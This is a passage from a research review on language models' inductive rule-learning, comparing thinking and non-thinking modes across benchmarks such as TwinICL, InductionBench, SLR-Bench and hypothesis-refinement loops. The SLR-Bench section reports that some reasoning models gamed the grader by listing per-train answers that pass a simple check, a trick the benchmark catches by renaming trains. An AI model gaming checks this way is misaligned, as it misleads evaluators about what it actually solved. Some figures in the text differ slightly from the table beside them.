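Li and colleagues suggest that induction suits fast thinking while other types of question need step-by-step work, but their own results make this doubtful. Chains of thought clearly helped with analogical questions, in which a model applies a known case to a new one. Yet scores on analogical and inductive questions had a correlation of 0.97 across all the models, as we would expect if both types draw on much the same ability. Whether reasoning helps probably depends on something more specific than whether a question is inductive, such as how easily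 a solver can describe the relevant detail of a photograph in words.

Training for reasoning had a small positive effect. The next table gives scores on the inductive questions for three sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, a model that accepts images. The first column of scores is for the original models with an ordinary chain of thought, and the second is for versions with further reinforcement learning on reasoning. The last is for the original models when a separate model picked the best of eight chains.

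| Model size | Chain of thought | After reinforcement learning | Best of eight chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 38.9% | 43.6% | 48.0% |
| 32 billion | 27.3% | 30.8% | 30.5% |
| 72 billion | 55.5% | 57.6% | 56.9% |

The gains from reinforcement learning are 2 to 5 points, not far beyond the margin of error, but all three are in the same direction. They do not contradict the other results, because every column involves written reasoning and none tests direct answers. The strongest models also reason at length and do well. GPT-5 scored 78.3 per cent on the inductive questions, while people scored 63.4 per cent on a smaller sample. But GPT-4.1, which has no thinking mode, scored 70.2 per cent.

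### When the prompt already gives the rule

*SyntaxBench* includes a task of deciding whether a string is a palindrome, which reads the same in both directions. Qwen3.6-27B, a 2026 model, did better on this task without thinking when it saw one or four examples, which looks like strong evidence against thinking.

| Examples in the prompt | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.9% | 95.5% |
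| 1 | 89.9% | 81.9% |
| 4 | 95.2% | 88.6% |

With four examples, the model got 55 of the 800 strings right only with thinking off and two right only with thinking on. These counts are inferred from the accuracy figures and the odds ratio of 27.5, which is the first count divided by the second. The difference is too large to be due to chance, and there were no unreadable answers that could explain it. Almost all of the drop in accuracy was on real palindromes, of which the model recognised 91 per cent with thinking off and 77 per cent with it on.

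But the task does not involve induction. The system prompt, an instruction that comes before the examples, sets the task, so the model only has to apply a known rule. This is why it could score 95.5 per cent with no examples. The result is still a warning for tests that do involve induction, because a single example gave the model no new information about palindromes but lowered its accuracy with thinking on by almost 14 points. Each example shows a question followed immediately by an answer, which may lead a thinking model to reason less before it answers. Larni and colleagues did not test this explanation.

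### Short sequences with hidden rules

The strongest matched evidence in favour of thinking comes from *TwinICL* (Xue, Lu and colleagues, 2026). They wrote 38 rules for sequences of named shapes. One rule is to return the second shape, so "pentagon, heart, square, triangle, circle" gives "heart". They presented every sequence both as text and as a picture, mainly to compare the two.

Xue and colleagues turned thinking on and off in GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, both current in 2026, for five of the rules. Each model saw 16 demonstrations and answered 100 new questions per rule. In some runs, the researchers added an instruction to learn the task from the demonstrations and reply with only the answer, without revealing the rule. The table gives accuracy on text inputs.

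| Hidden rule | GPT-5.4, off | GPT-5.4, on | GPT-5.4 with instruction, off | GPT-5.4 with instruction, on | Qwen3.5, off | Qwen3.5, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent of 11 shapes | 100% | 96% | 100% | 100% | 96% | 99% |
| Merge neighbouring duplicates | 99% | 52% | 100% | 100% | 54% | 97% |
| Reverse seven shapes | 100% | 65% | 100% | 100% | 95% | 96% |
| Move the first two of seven to the end | 13% | 72% | 100% | 100% | 28% | 97% |
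| Second of five shapes | 27% | 69% | 21% | 100% | 51% | 83% |
| Average | 67.8% | 70.8% | 84.2% | 100% | 64.8% | 94.4% |

Thinking raised Qwen3.5's average accuracy by almost 30 points, from 65.8 to 94.6 per cent, and the instruction hardly changed either average. The only clear loss was on reversing a sequence, where its accuracy with the instruction fell from 97 to 87 per cent.

Xue and colleagues also ran the models with the rule stated in the prompt. With thinking off and the same 16 demonstrations, Qwen3.5 then averaged 97.8 per cent and GPT-5.4 got everything right. Both models could apply the rules without writing out any reasoning, so most of their errors came from failing to work out the rule. GPT-5.4 had the most trouble with "second of five shapes". With the instruction and no thinking it scored 21 per cent, about the same as picking a shape at random, and with thinking it scored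 100. This is good evidence that a chain of thought can help a model find a rule, not just apply one.

Without the instruction, thinking raised GPT-5.4's accuracy on two rules but cut it sharply on two others, including a drop from 99 to 52 per cent on merging duplicates. The instruction removed these losses completely, so the model could clearly infer the rules. It may have misunderstood the prompt, which was just a list of questions and answers with no explanation. It may also have added words to its answers, which the scoring counted as errors. The instruction addresses both problems at once, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations. A tester who left it out and looked only at those two rules would have concluded that reasoning makes induction much worse.

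The results changed again when the models were given pictures. Without the instruction, thinking raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 59.4 to 98.6 per cent but lowered Qwen3.5's from 38.2 to 26.6. When Xue and colleagues added a caption naming the shapes in each picture, thinking raised Qwen3.5's accuracy from 61.8 to 80.8 per cent, and with both captions and the instruction, from 72.4 to 97.0. Thinking thus helped Qwen3.5 when the pictures were described in words, but could lower its accuracy when it had to interpret them itself.

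The two conditions were not perfectly matched. GPT-5.4 ran at either no reasoning effort or high effort, so the results don't show how much thinking it needed. Qwen3.5 could use up to 32,768 tokens for thinking, but only 256 for a direct answer. The 256-token limit was reasonable because it is more than enough for a list of seven shapes but leaves little room for hidden reasoning. The experiment used only one draw of demonstrations for each rule. Xue and colleagues picked the five rules because models did much worse on them with pictures than with text, and left out some of the hardest rules in the collection. One of those is to say whether two particular neighbours in a sequence match. Six open-weight models stayed close to guessing on that kind of rule with thinking off, and nobody has reported how they do with thinking on.

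### Rules that gain and rules that lose

The rules that reasoning helped with in *TwinICL* are operations that a short phrase can name, and a single demonstration can refute a wrong guess. If a model suspects "first of five shapes", any example with a different answer rules it out. Sixteen demonstrations leave few sensible alternatives. This suits models that check their guesses in writing, which thinking models do more often. Nyandwi and colleagues found that thinking models considered alternatives in 22 to 52 per cent of their replies, depending on the benchmark, compared with 4 to 18 per cent for direct-answer models. This barely raised accuracy on mathematics problems, but those problems do not require a model to infer a hidden rule.

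Artificial grammars have the opposite properties. A full description is long, a short one is usually wrong, and valid strings alone cannot show that a rule is too broad. The model also did badly with reasoning on the vehicles, where a simple rule covered most cases and it had to memorize the exceptions. Photographs fall in between because the result depends on whether the model can put the relevant details into words.

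However, the kind of rule cannot be the whole explanation. The list functions that Zheng and colleagues used are also operations with short names, yet reasoning lowered accuracy on them. Their models were older and wrote short chains of thought after three demonstrations, whereas the *TwinICL* models were trained in long reasoning and saw 16. Any of these differences could explain why the effect of reasoning reversed.

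The same problem affects the grammar results, because every model in that test dates from 2024. o1-preview's 57.7 per cent suggests that training in long reasoning did not at first make models reliable on these grammars, but o1-preview was among the earliest models to have that training. There appear to be no published results for a 2026 model on these grammars with thinking on and off, so it is unknown whether models still struggle with them.

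## String-rewriting rules that the examples fully determine

In the artificial-grammar test, the 15 valid strings could never show that a rule was too broad, so some wrong answers were reasonable guesses. In *InductionBench*, Hua and colleagues gave models enough examples to leave only one possible answer, which a known algorithm can find efficiently. The six models they tested, from 2024 and January 2025, still failed most of the harder tasks, but the better of the two reasoning models did far better than the rest.

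### Rules that depend on neighbouring letters

Each task has a hidden function that turns one string of letters into another. The function goes through the string one letter at a time and keeps, replaces or deletes each letter, depending on the letters nearby. The window, k, is the number of letters that affect each choice, including the current one.

In an input-strictly-local function, the result for each letter depends only on that letter and the k − 1 letters before it in the input. *InductionBench* also has two output-based classes. In a left-output-strictly-local function, the result depends on the last k − 1 letters written to the output. A right-output-strictly-local function processes the input from right to left, so the result for each letter depends on the letters that follow it in the output.

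The rule "a becomes b after b", with a window of 2, gives different outputs for the input baa in the input-based and left-output versions. In the input-based version, the first a follows a b and changes, but the second a follows an a and stays, so the output is bba. In the left-output version, the first a has already become b when the function reaches the second, so both change and the output is bbb.

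### Recovering the smallest rule

A characteristic sample is a set of examples that fully determines the function. For an input-based function, it contains every string no longer than the window. With the alphabet {a,b}, a window of 2 and the rule "a becomes b after b", the sample has six input-output pairs, and only the input ba changes.

| Input | Output | What a learner can conclude |
|---|---|---|
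| a | a | a at the start stays a |
| b | b | b at the start stays b |
| aa | aa | a after a stays a |
| ab | ab | b after a stays b |
| ba | bb | a after b becomes b |
| bb | bb | b after b stays b |

A learner can work out what each letter adds by comparing the output for a string with the output for the same string minus its last letter. For example, b gives b and ba gives bb, so the a must have added a b. Every letter of every longer string is in one of these six situations, so the table covers all possible inputs. For the letters of baab, the table gives b, b, a and b. The learner is guaranteed to recover the rule exactly, whereas the general bound on sample size guarantees only that the error is probably small.

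The guarantee holds only if the learner knows what kind of function to look for. The left-output version of the rule produces the same six pairs, and the two versions first differ on baa. The prompt therefore states the function class, the window and the alphabet. In the published version of the paper, Hua and colleagues mention a variant that withholds the class and the window. In that variant, these six pairs alone would not determine the rule.

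Some models failed even on functions this small. On ten input-based functions with two letters, a window of 2 and one rule, o3-mini found rules that reproduced every example for all ten. The other five models did so for three to six.

### How the tasks grow

With four letters and a window of 4, the characteristic sample has 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 = 340 pairs. An input-based rule that depends on three preceding letters changes the string in only one of these pairs, and a model has to detect that change.

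Hua and colleagues measure the search space by the number of ways to choose which strings trigger a change. There are 4⁴ = 256 four-letter strings, so for three rules the number is:

(256 × 255 × 254) / (3 × 2 × 1) = 2,763,520

This total leaves out what each change is. A letter can become any of the three others or disappear, which multiplies the total by 4³, to about 177 million. A good learner doesn't search through these candidates, because it can fill in a table as in the smallest case. The size of the search space therefore reflects the task's difficulty only for a solver that guesses whole sets of rules.

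### What the models recovered

The experiment measures success in three ways. Recall is the share of the true rules that the model found, and precision is the share of the model's rules that are true. If there are three true rules and a model states four, two of them correct, its recall is 67 per cent and its precision is 50 per cent. The third measure, compatibility, is pass or fail, and a model passes only if its stated rules reproduce every example in the prompt.

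The main table covers functions with four letters, a window of 4 and three rules. Each prompt had twice as many examples as the characteristic sample, or about 680 for the input-based functions. Each cell gives recall, precision and compatibility as percentages.

| Model | Input-based | Left-output | Right-output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 / 5 / 0 | 10 / 6 / 0 | 10 / 11 / 0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 10 / 4 / 0 | 7 / 1 / 0 | 13 / 2 / 0 |
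| GPT-4o | 10 / 3 / 0 | 13 / 4 / 0 | 17 / 7 / 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 13 / 2 / 0 | 23 / 3 / 0 | 3 / 0 / 0 |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | 37 / 22 / 0 | 43 / 32 / 0 | 27 / 18 / 0 |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 73 / 60 / 10 | 67 / 69 / 10 | 63 / 62 / 30 |

The o3-mini model reproduced all the examples for five of 30 functions, and no other model did so for any. It found about two thirds of the individual rules, but one missing or wrong rule is enough to fail on compatibility. The ordinary models found few true rules and produced many false ones.

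Both reasoning models did much better than the ordinary models on these rules, although Jin and colleagues had found the opposite on their card and chess games. o1-mini's lead was less consistent than o3-mini's. For example, o1-mini reproduced all the examples for nine of 90 right-output functions with two letters, compared with 16 for DeepSeek-V3 and 55 for o3-mini.

The size of the window mattered most. The next table gives compatibility for input-based functions with four letters and three rules.

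| | Window of 2 | Window of 3 | Window of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in the characteristic sample | 20 | 84 | 340 |
| o3-mini | 90% | 80% | 10% |
| o1-mini | 80% | 10% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 40% | 10% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Prompt length is probably not the main reason larger windows are harder, although larger windows do make prompts longer. With two letters and a window of 4, the characteristic sample has only 30 pairs, but o3-mini reproduced all the examples for just two functions in ten. With four letters and a window of 3, the sample is almost three times as large, yet the model reproduced all the examples for eight in ten.

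The most common error was missing a rule completely. The next most common was stating a rule too broadly, such as "c becomes b after b" when the true condition was "after ab". Models seldom found the right condition but gave the wrong replacement. They mostly struggled to work out when a change happens, which requires comparing many examples.

### When more examples lowered success

As Hua and colleagues added new examples, average compatibility fell steeply, nearly to zero at four and five times the characteristic sample, even though more examples cannot make a determined rule less certain. When they instead lengthened the prompt by repeating the characteristic sample, compatibility dropped with the second copy but changed little with further copies, so length alone cannot explain the steeper fall.

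They conclude that the models do not reason robustly, since additional evidence should help or at least do no harm. But the new examples also differ from the repeated ones in length. For input-based functions, the characteristic sample already contains every string up to the length of the window, so any new string must be longer. In a longer string, several rules can apply at different places, and the model has to work out which letter caused which change. A careful solver could ignore these strings, but one that tries to explain them all has more work.

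Compatibility also gets harder to meet as examples are added, because the rules must reproduce all of them. This should not matter for an input-based answer that keeps to the stated window, since rules that are right on every short string are also right on every long one. It would matter if a model patched its answer with conditions longer than the window.

More examples do not always lower accuracy. On *MIR-Bench*, it usually levelled off as examples were added. In *MatheMagic* (2025), models inferred altered rules of mathematics from examples and answered new questions. GPT-5's accuracy rose from 73.3 per cent with eight examples to 83.3 with 64 and 87.2 with 512, while GPT-4o-mini's rose from 40.3 to 47.2. Both tests score answers to new inputs, whereas *InductionBench* requires a full set of rules. A similar example can help a model answer a new input.

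### What the experiment leaves open

Each cell in the tables covers only ten functions from one class, so a compatibility of 10 per cent means one success. A model that could solve a quarter of such functions would score zero on ten of them about 6 per cent of the time. The broad pattern is more reliable because it holds across dozens of settings.

All six models were instructed to reason step by step and none answered directly, so the experiment can't show whether written reasoning helped any particular model. The best evidence comes from the benchmark's leaderboard, which uses a separate set of 1,080 questions with five to eight letters. It includes Llama 3.3 70B and a reasoning version that DeepSeek made by training that model on R1's chains of thought. With a weighting that limits the influence of the largest tasks, the original reproduced all the examples for 0.9 per cent of functions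 and the reasoning version for 8.6 per cent. With the standard weighting, which strongly favours large windows, the scores were 0.1 and 0.8 per cent, and the reasoning version had the lower recall. The choice of weighting also moves o3-mini's compatibility from 5.7 to 33.9 per cent, so the headline score is not very informative by itself.

Recall and precision count a rule only if it matches the answer key exactly. This is reasonable because each function has a unique shortest set of rules, but a model that splits one rule into several cases gets no credit for any of them. Splitting can also introduce real errors. The paper presents "a becomes b after ab or bb" as a longer way to write "a becomes b after b", but the two differ on the input ba, where nothing comes before the b. The longer version therefore fails on one of the six pairs in the smallest sample.

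The models also had no code tools. With them, a model could run a known learning algorithm, or at least check its rules against all 680 examples. Hua and colleagues think models might cheat by using these algorithms, so they propose another class, in which the result depends on both input and output letters, because no known algorithm learns it reliably from finite data.

### Longer chains of replacements

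There appear to be no published *InductionBench* scores for models from 2026. The closest newer test is *PBEBench* (2026), which also uses string rewriting. Its hidden programs apply several replacements in a fixed order, and the order matters. For example, replacing "ab" with "c" and then "cc" with "a" turns "abab" into "a", while the reverse order gives "cc". *PBEBench* reports a large gap between models that reason at length and those that do not, and finds that even with compute-heavy search, models solve fewer than 5 per cent of hard problems with long chains of replacements.

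*ReaComp* (Naik, Mathur and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5 solved 72.4 per cent of problems with two to five replacements in a single attempt, while gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from 2025, solved 62.5 per cent. With up to 32 attempts and a program to check them, gpt-oss-120b solved 93.8 per cent. The same method solved 68.4 per cent of a harder set with two to 20 replacements.

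A program counts as correct here if it reproduces the given examples, even if it is not the intended program. On the harder set, gpt-oss-120b's successful programs were clearly more complex than the intended ones. Some of them probably fit the examples without capturing the rule, so these scores can't be compared directly with recall on *InductionBench*.

Naik and colleagues also tested an agent, based on the 2026 model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, that could write and run code for each problem. It solved 87.2 per cent of the easier set but 24.9 per cent of the harder one. The researchers then had coding agents study about 100 earlier attempts and write general-purpose solvers. Seven of these solvers together solved 84.7 per cent of the harder set without using a language model. For long rules, writing reusable search programs therefore worked better than reasoning through each problem separately.

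### Trains and logical rules

*InductionBench* supplies enough examples to determine the rule. *SLR* (Helff, Omar and colleagues, 2025) instead accepts any rule that fits the examples. In its benchmark, SLR-Bench, a model reads descriptions of eastbound and westbound trains and must write a rule that separates them, such as "the train has a yellow car". The model writes the rule in Prolog, a logic programming language, and a program runs it on every train. The 1,000 test problems range from two trains and a one-condition rule to 32 trains and a five-condition rule.

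Helff and colleagues ran several of Alibaba's 2025 Qwen3 models on the benchmark with thinking on and off, a comparison that *InductionBench* lacks. The accuracies below come from their cumulative scores, and the token counts are averages per problem.

| Model | Accuracy, off | Accuracy, on | Tokens, off | Tokens, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 20.5% | 34.5% | 1,470 | 9,770 |
| Qwen3-8B | 23.0% | 38.0% | 1,570 | 10,170 |
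| Qwen3-14B | 28.0% | 37.5% | 900 | 8,990 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 26.0% | 39.5% | 1,310 | 8,620 |
| Qwen3-32B | 29.5% | 45.0% | 630 | 7,730 |

Thinking raised accuracy by 10 to 16 points in all five. With the smallest Qwen3 model, which has 0.6 billion parameters, it lowered accuracy from 7.5 to 1 per cent. A Prolog rule is usually much shorter than 630 tokens, so the models probably still wrote out some reasoning with thinking off, and the table mostly compares long reasoning with short. Merely asking for a chain of thought had a much smaller effect, raising Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 28 to 29.5 per cent and lowering Llama 3.1 8B's from 19 to 17.

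When Helff and colleagues sorted the replies of a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 by length, the shortest tenth were right 96 per cent of the time and the longest three tenths were never right. They take long replies as a sign that reasoning has gone wrong. But harder problems also lead to longer replies, and the comparison does not hold difficulty constant, so it does not show that long reasoning causes errors.

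Varying the effort of one model on the same problems avoids this confusion. AIML-TUDA's *Reward Hacking & SLR-Bench Leaderboard* listed these accuracies in July 2026:

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 54.8% | 67.8% | 79.5% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 44.2% | 55.0% | 67.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 47.5% | 47.2% | 65.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 37.8% | 47.0% | 51.0% |

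Each of these models did clearly better at high effort than at low effort. GPT-5 had the best overall score, 81.8 per cent, followed by Gemini 3 Flash with 80.8. Both solved nearly all the problems in the two easier tiers but only about half of those in the hardest tier (50 and 54 per cent). GPT-4o solved 1 per cent of that tier. The leaderboard had no Claude models and only the Mini version of GPT-5.4, so the strongest models of 2026 may do better.

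Some reasoning models also listed answers for individual trains, such as "train 0 is eastbound", instead of writing a general rule. Such a list passes a simple check but can't classify a new train. AIML-TUDA detects these lists by renaming the trains and running the answer again, and does not count them as correct. GPT-5 Nano gave such lists for 368 of the 1,000 problems at medium effort. More reasoning improved GPT-5 Mini's accuracy but also increased the number of lists it gave, from none at low effort to 83 at high effort. GPT-5 gave four and Gemini 3 Flash gave none.

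SLR-Bench measures only how well models find a rule that fits the examples, because renaming trains does not test whether the rule would sort new trains correctly.

The strongest models from early 2026 no longer fail on smaller, well-known problems. *ALBI* (2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro on 30 standard tasks in learning logical rules, including small programs and the rules of games. All three solved every task, averaging 1.4 to 1.7 rounds in which the model proposed rules and a program tested them. Popper, a conventional rule-learning program, also solved all 30, in a quarter of the time the fastest language model took.

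## Proposing, testing and applying rules as separate steps

A free chain of thought mixes proposing a rule, testing it on the examples and applying it to a new input. Separating these steps in a loop lets ordinary software do the testing and applying. In *ALBI*, models from 2026 proposed logical rules, a program tested them, and the models tried again after a failure. Researchers had built loops like this by 2023, before the first reasoning models.

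The first results come from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and other models from 2023 and 2024, so they are out of date as measures of what models can do. They are still useful for showing whether models go wrong when proposing, testing or applying rules.

### One round of hypothesis refinement

Qiu and colleagues designed a loop called iterative hypothesis refinement. It relies on an interpreter, a program that can run a written rule on an input. For rules about lists, GPT-4 translates its own sentence into a Python function, and Python runs the function. The loop has four steps:

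1. Show the model the examples and have it propose N rules.
2. Run every rule on every example.
3. Keep the rule that gets the most examples right, and stop if it gets them all right.
4. Otherwise, show the model the examples on which that rule failed, with the expected output and the rule's output, and return to step 1.

The loop ends after T rounds even if no rule fits. Qiu and colleagues allowed at most three rounds of up to five rules each, so GPT-4 had up to 15 attempts.

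Suppose that [2,5,9] gives 2, [1,4,3] gives 1 and [6,2,8] gives 6, and that the model proposes three rules in the first round.

| Proposed rule | [2,5,9] → 2 | [1,4,3] → 1 | [6,2,8] → 6 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest item | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Length minus one | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1/3 |
| Largest item | 9 | 4 | 8 | 0/3 |

The program keeps "smallest item" and reports that it gave 2 instead of 6 for [6,2,8]. In the second round, the model might propose "first item", which scores 3/3 and ends the loop. But "smallest item, or 6 if the list contains a 6" also scores 3/3. Given the new list [7,3,4], "first item" returns 7 and the patched rule returns 3.

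When given feedback, GPT-4 tended to patch its rule instead of starting again. In one task, its first rule was to remove the number 2 from a list. After feedback, its rule was to remove 6 if the list contained it and otherwise remove 2. Patching rarely leads to the right rule if the first idea was completely wrong.

### What the loop gained, and the puzzle it exposed

Qiu and colleagues tested the June 2023 version of GPT-4 on MiniSCAN, List Functions and MiniARC, which appeared earlier, and on a fourth dataset, ACRE, in which the model must work out which objects set off a machine. The table compares direct answers with the full loop of five rules and three rounds. A task counts as error-free if the model gets all of the task's new inputs right.

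| Dataset | Outputs right, direct | Outputs right, loop | Error-free tasks, direct | Error-free tasks, loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACRE | 64.0% | 82.5% | 28.0% | 59.0% |
| MiniSCAN | 61.7% | 93.3% | 0.0% | 85.0% |
| List Functions | 65.1% | 71.2% | 39.6% | 61.2% |
| MiniARC | 33.1% | 18.7% | 13.8% | 14.6% |

The loop improved results most on error-free tasks, because a program applies the same rule to every input. It also did better than direct answering on lists longer than those in the examples.

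When GPT-4 proposed one rule, without feedback, running that rule gave the right output in 51.6 per cent of cases on List Functions, well below the model's accuracy when it answered directly. Five proposals raised the score from 51.6 to 62.4 per cent, and three rounds of five raised it to 71.2 per cent. The extra proposals helped only because a program could test them and pick out the good ones. A majority vote among five direct answers, with no such test, left accuracy at 65.0 per cent.

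On MiniARC, the loop lowered accuracy on individual outputs. GPT-4 often described these grids cell by cell. In one puzzle, a shape falls and any row it completes disappears, as in Tetris. One person wrote, "Drop the object. If a full row is created, delete it", while GPT-4 listed conditions about the numbers in neighbouring cells. Qiu and colleagues call language models "phenomenal" at proposing hypotheses, but their results on grids do not fit that description.

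When GPT-4 applied the rules it had proposed, instead of leaving that to the interpreter, the share of error-free MiniSCAN tasks fell from more than 80 per cent to almost zero. This is the "puzzling" result in the paper's title. Neither chain-of-thought prompting nor majority voting closed the gap. The result looks strange because people who have worked out a rule can usually use it. It is less strange when the solver must apply a rule repeatedly within one sentence, because the interpreter makes no mistakes, while a single mistake by the model makes the whole output wrong.

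The amount of work in each step seems to explain other results from that period too. Chen, Sætre and Miyao (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Inductive Reasoning Capabilities and Problem Solving*, gave GPT-4 an order of priority for 20 colours and asked it to sort a jumbled list. It sorted the whole list correctly 24 per cent of the time. When it saw the sorted list and had to infer the order of priority, it succeeded 97 per cent of the time, since the list shows the order almost directly. When the task was to group polygons, GPT-4 did better at applying the rules (95 per cent) than at inferring them (74 per cent).

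### Programs and rule libraries

*Hypothesis Search* (2023) describes a similar method. A model proposes hypotheses in plain language, then writes programs that implement them and make the predictions. Removing either step made the results worse. A short hypothesis in English can narrow down which programs are worth writing, and turning it into a program makes it exact enough to test.

*Large Language Models can Learn Rules* (Zhu, Xue and colleagues, 2023) introduced Hypotheses-to-Theories, a method for problems that need many small rules instead of one. One of the paper's tasks is addition in unfamiliar number systems. In base 16, for example, 5 + 8 is D, but a model may give the decimal answer, 13.

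In the first stage, the model works through training questions in a chain of thought and states every rule it uses. A program counts how often each rule appears (its coverage) and how often the answers containing it are right (its confidence). If "5 + 8 = D" appears in 20 answers and 18 are right, its confidence is 0.9. Rules that pass a threshold on both measures go into a library. In the second stage, the library becomes part of the prompt, and the model looks up rules instead of making them up.

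Zhu and colleagues report gains of 10 to 30 percentage points in most cases. With chain-of-thought prompts, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 57.4 to 78.4 per cent on addition and from 50.6 to 64.3 per cent on family relationships. GPT-3.5 gained only 3.3 points on addition. On family relationships, its accuracy rose from 21.2 to 37.6 per cent with its own library of rules and to 48.4 per cent with GPT-4's. Much of its trouble was therefore in finding the rules.

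These gains are weak evidence about learning from a handful of examples, because the libraries came from 900 training questions for addition and 2,000 for family relationships. The rules are also tested indirectly, so a wrong rule keeps a high confidence if the answers it appears in happen to be right, and a correct rule loses confidence when another step in the chain causes a wrong answer.

### Whether running code is enough

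SolverLearner, a method from 2024, leaves applying the rule entirely to software. The model writes a function from the examples, and a code interpreter runs it on new inputs. Its designers reported accuracy close to 100 per cent in most cases and concluded that language models are remarkably good at induction but comparatively weak at deduction, especially under rules that contradict what is normally true.

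Yan and colleagues dispute this. On the 693 functions of *MIR-Bench*, the best of their original 15 models got less than 70 per cent of outputs right, and most got less than 40 per cent. But the models had to work out the outputs themselves and may have failed at that step, so these scores do not refute SolverLearner.

In another experiment on *MIR-Bench*, Yan and colleagues had models write a program from the examples and then ran it. With 16 examples, this raised accuracy by 1.2 points for GPT-4o and 5.7 for Mistral Large 2, and lowered it by 2.9 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. If the models had usually found the right function and then misapplied it, running the code should have produced a large gain for all three. More likely, many of the programs were wrong. SolverLearner probably scored near-perfectly because the rules it was tested on were easier to find.

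For short rules, finding the rule has since become a bigger problem than applying it. The models in *The Curse of CoT* already applied rules better than they inferred them, and GPT-5.4 applied the rules in *TwinICL* without error even with thinking off. A code interpreter can add little in such cases.

### Right answers without the right rule

In *MIRAGE*, GPT-4o predicted the right output much more often than it stated the right rule, which suggests that it often answered without the rule. But outputs might also be easier to guess than rules. To test this, Li and colleagues gave GPT-4o three examples, one of them altered to break the rule. Its accuracy fell from 66 to 15 per cent on outputs and from 50 to 13 per cent on rules. The predictions therefore depended on the examples about as much as the stated rules did. Yan and colleagues found tolerance for errors with dozens of examples, but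 here one wrong example in three made most direct predictions wrong.

Li and colleagues also varied how close the examples were to the new input. With five examples of five-number lists, GPT-4o normally got 66 per cent of outputs right. Its accuracy rose to 84 per cent when every number in each example differed by at most one from the number in the same position in the new input, and fell to 49 per cent when no number was that close. A solver that had found the rule would not need nearby examples to apply it, although they might help it find the rule.

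A stronger test is to check how well a model that has solved one input does on others. After GPT-4o had solved an input with the help of close examples, it got more than 90 per cent of that input's nearest neighbours right in one setting, but only about 50 per cent of all possible inputs in another. In many cases, then, the model had found something that worked only near the examples.

Chain-of-thought prompting changed this pattern. The next table shows GPT-4o's results on 200 questions per test. "Refinement" means the loop by Qiu and colleagues, with up to three rounds.

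| Method | Lists, rule stated | Lists, output right | Strings, rule stated | Strings, output right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 46% | 76% | 47% | 70% |
| Direct, after five solved problems | 63% | 76% | 52% | 78% |
| Chain of thought | 50% | 57% | 52% | 62% |
| Refinement, one rule per round | 56% | 68% | 43% | 71% |
| Refinement, five rules per round | 66% | 79% | 49% | 67% |

On lists, a chain of thought raised GPT-4o's rate of correct rules by four points, which could be chance, and lowered its rate of correct outputs by 19 points, leaving the two rates only seven points apart. Plausibly, the chain of thought made GPT-4o rely on its stated rule, which was often wrong, instead of a shortcut that had often worked.

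Refinement with five rules per round did best on lists, but it beat direct answers after five solved problems by only three points, and it did worse on strings. Li and colleagues allowed no outside tools, so GPT-4o apparently had to run the candidate rules itself instead of using an interpreter. The interpreter was the part of the loop that mattered most in the experiments by Qiu and colleagues.

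*An Incomplete Loop* (2024) also compares the accuracy of models' hypotheses with their success at the task. GPT models learning an unfamiliar vocabulary translated slightly better when their hypotheses were correct, but the paper's other tasks did not show the same relation.

### Stating and acting in Hero's Journey

Models from 2026 show the same split, and in both directions. In Hero's Journey, Zheng and colleagues score how well a model states the rule from 0 to 1. Their score for acting multiplies the share of adventures won by a measure of efficiency:

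(n/t − 1) / (n − 1)

Here n is the number of attempts that trying every option would take, and t is the number the model used. Winning at the first attempt scores 1, and winning only at the last scores 0. With five options, a win at the third attempt scores 0.17. (The paper's worked example gives 0.42, which does not follow from its formula.)

Stating a rule is neither necessary nor sufficient for using it. In one task, a guardian's class determines the size of weapon needed to defeat it, except that every "chirurgeon" requires the same weapon whatever its class. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash scored 0.60 for acting on this rule and zero for stating it. In another task, the guardian's class determines an extra action, such as drinking a potion, and its role determines whether that action comes before or after buying the weapon. GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.42 for stating this rule but only 0.03 for acting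 on it.

A model that succeeds without stating a rule may still have used the evidence for one. Zheng and colleagues varied how many relevant demonstrations GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-OSS-120B saw. In four of the eight tasks, scores rose until the demonstrations were just enough to determine the rule, and doubling that number made little difference. We would expect this if the models were inferring something like the rule. In a task where the guardian's class decides whether its role affects the size or the colour of the weapon, scores instead rose and fell with the chance of winning by copying a weapon from the demonstrations.

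Zheng and colleagues also retested hypothesis refinement, which raised the score for acting by an average of 0.059. The table shows the two models and the two kinds of task separately, with averages calculated from the paper's figures.

| Model | Choosing a weapon, alone | Choosing a weapon, refinement | Finding a procedure, alone | Finding a procedure, refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
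| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.32 | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.20 |

The whole average gain comes from Qwen3.5-27B's improvement in choosing weapons. GPT-5.4-mini improved a little on weapons but lost slightly more than that on procedures. GPT-5.4-mini may already do much of the same checking without the loop, but Zheng and colleagues limited each output to 512 tokens, which left little room for long reasoning with or without the loop.

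Multi-step tasks are hard partly because the model has to carry out the rule. GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.27 higher when it only had to name the right procedure than when it had to perform it, though the score for performing it also falls with each wasted attempt.

Loops can still help newer models a great deal when a program does the checking, as they did for gpt-oss-120b on string-rewriting problems.

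### Training models to state rules

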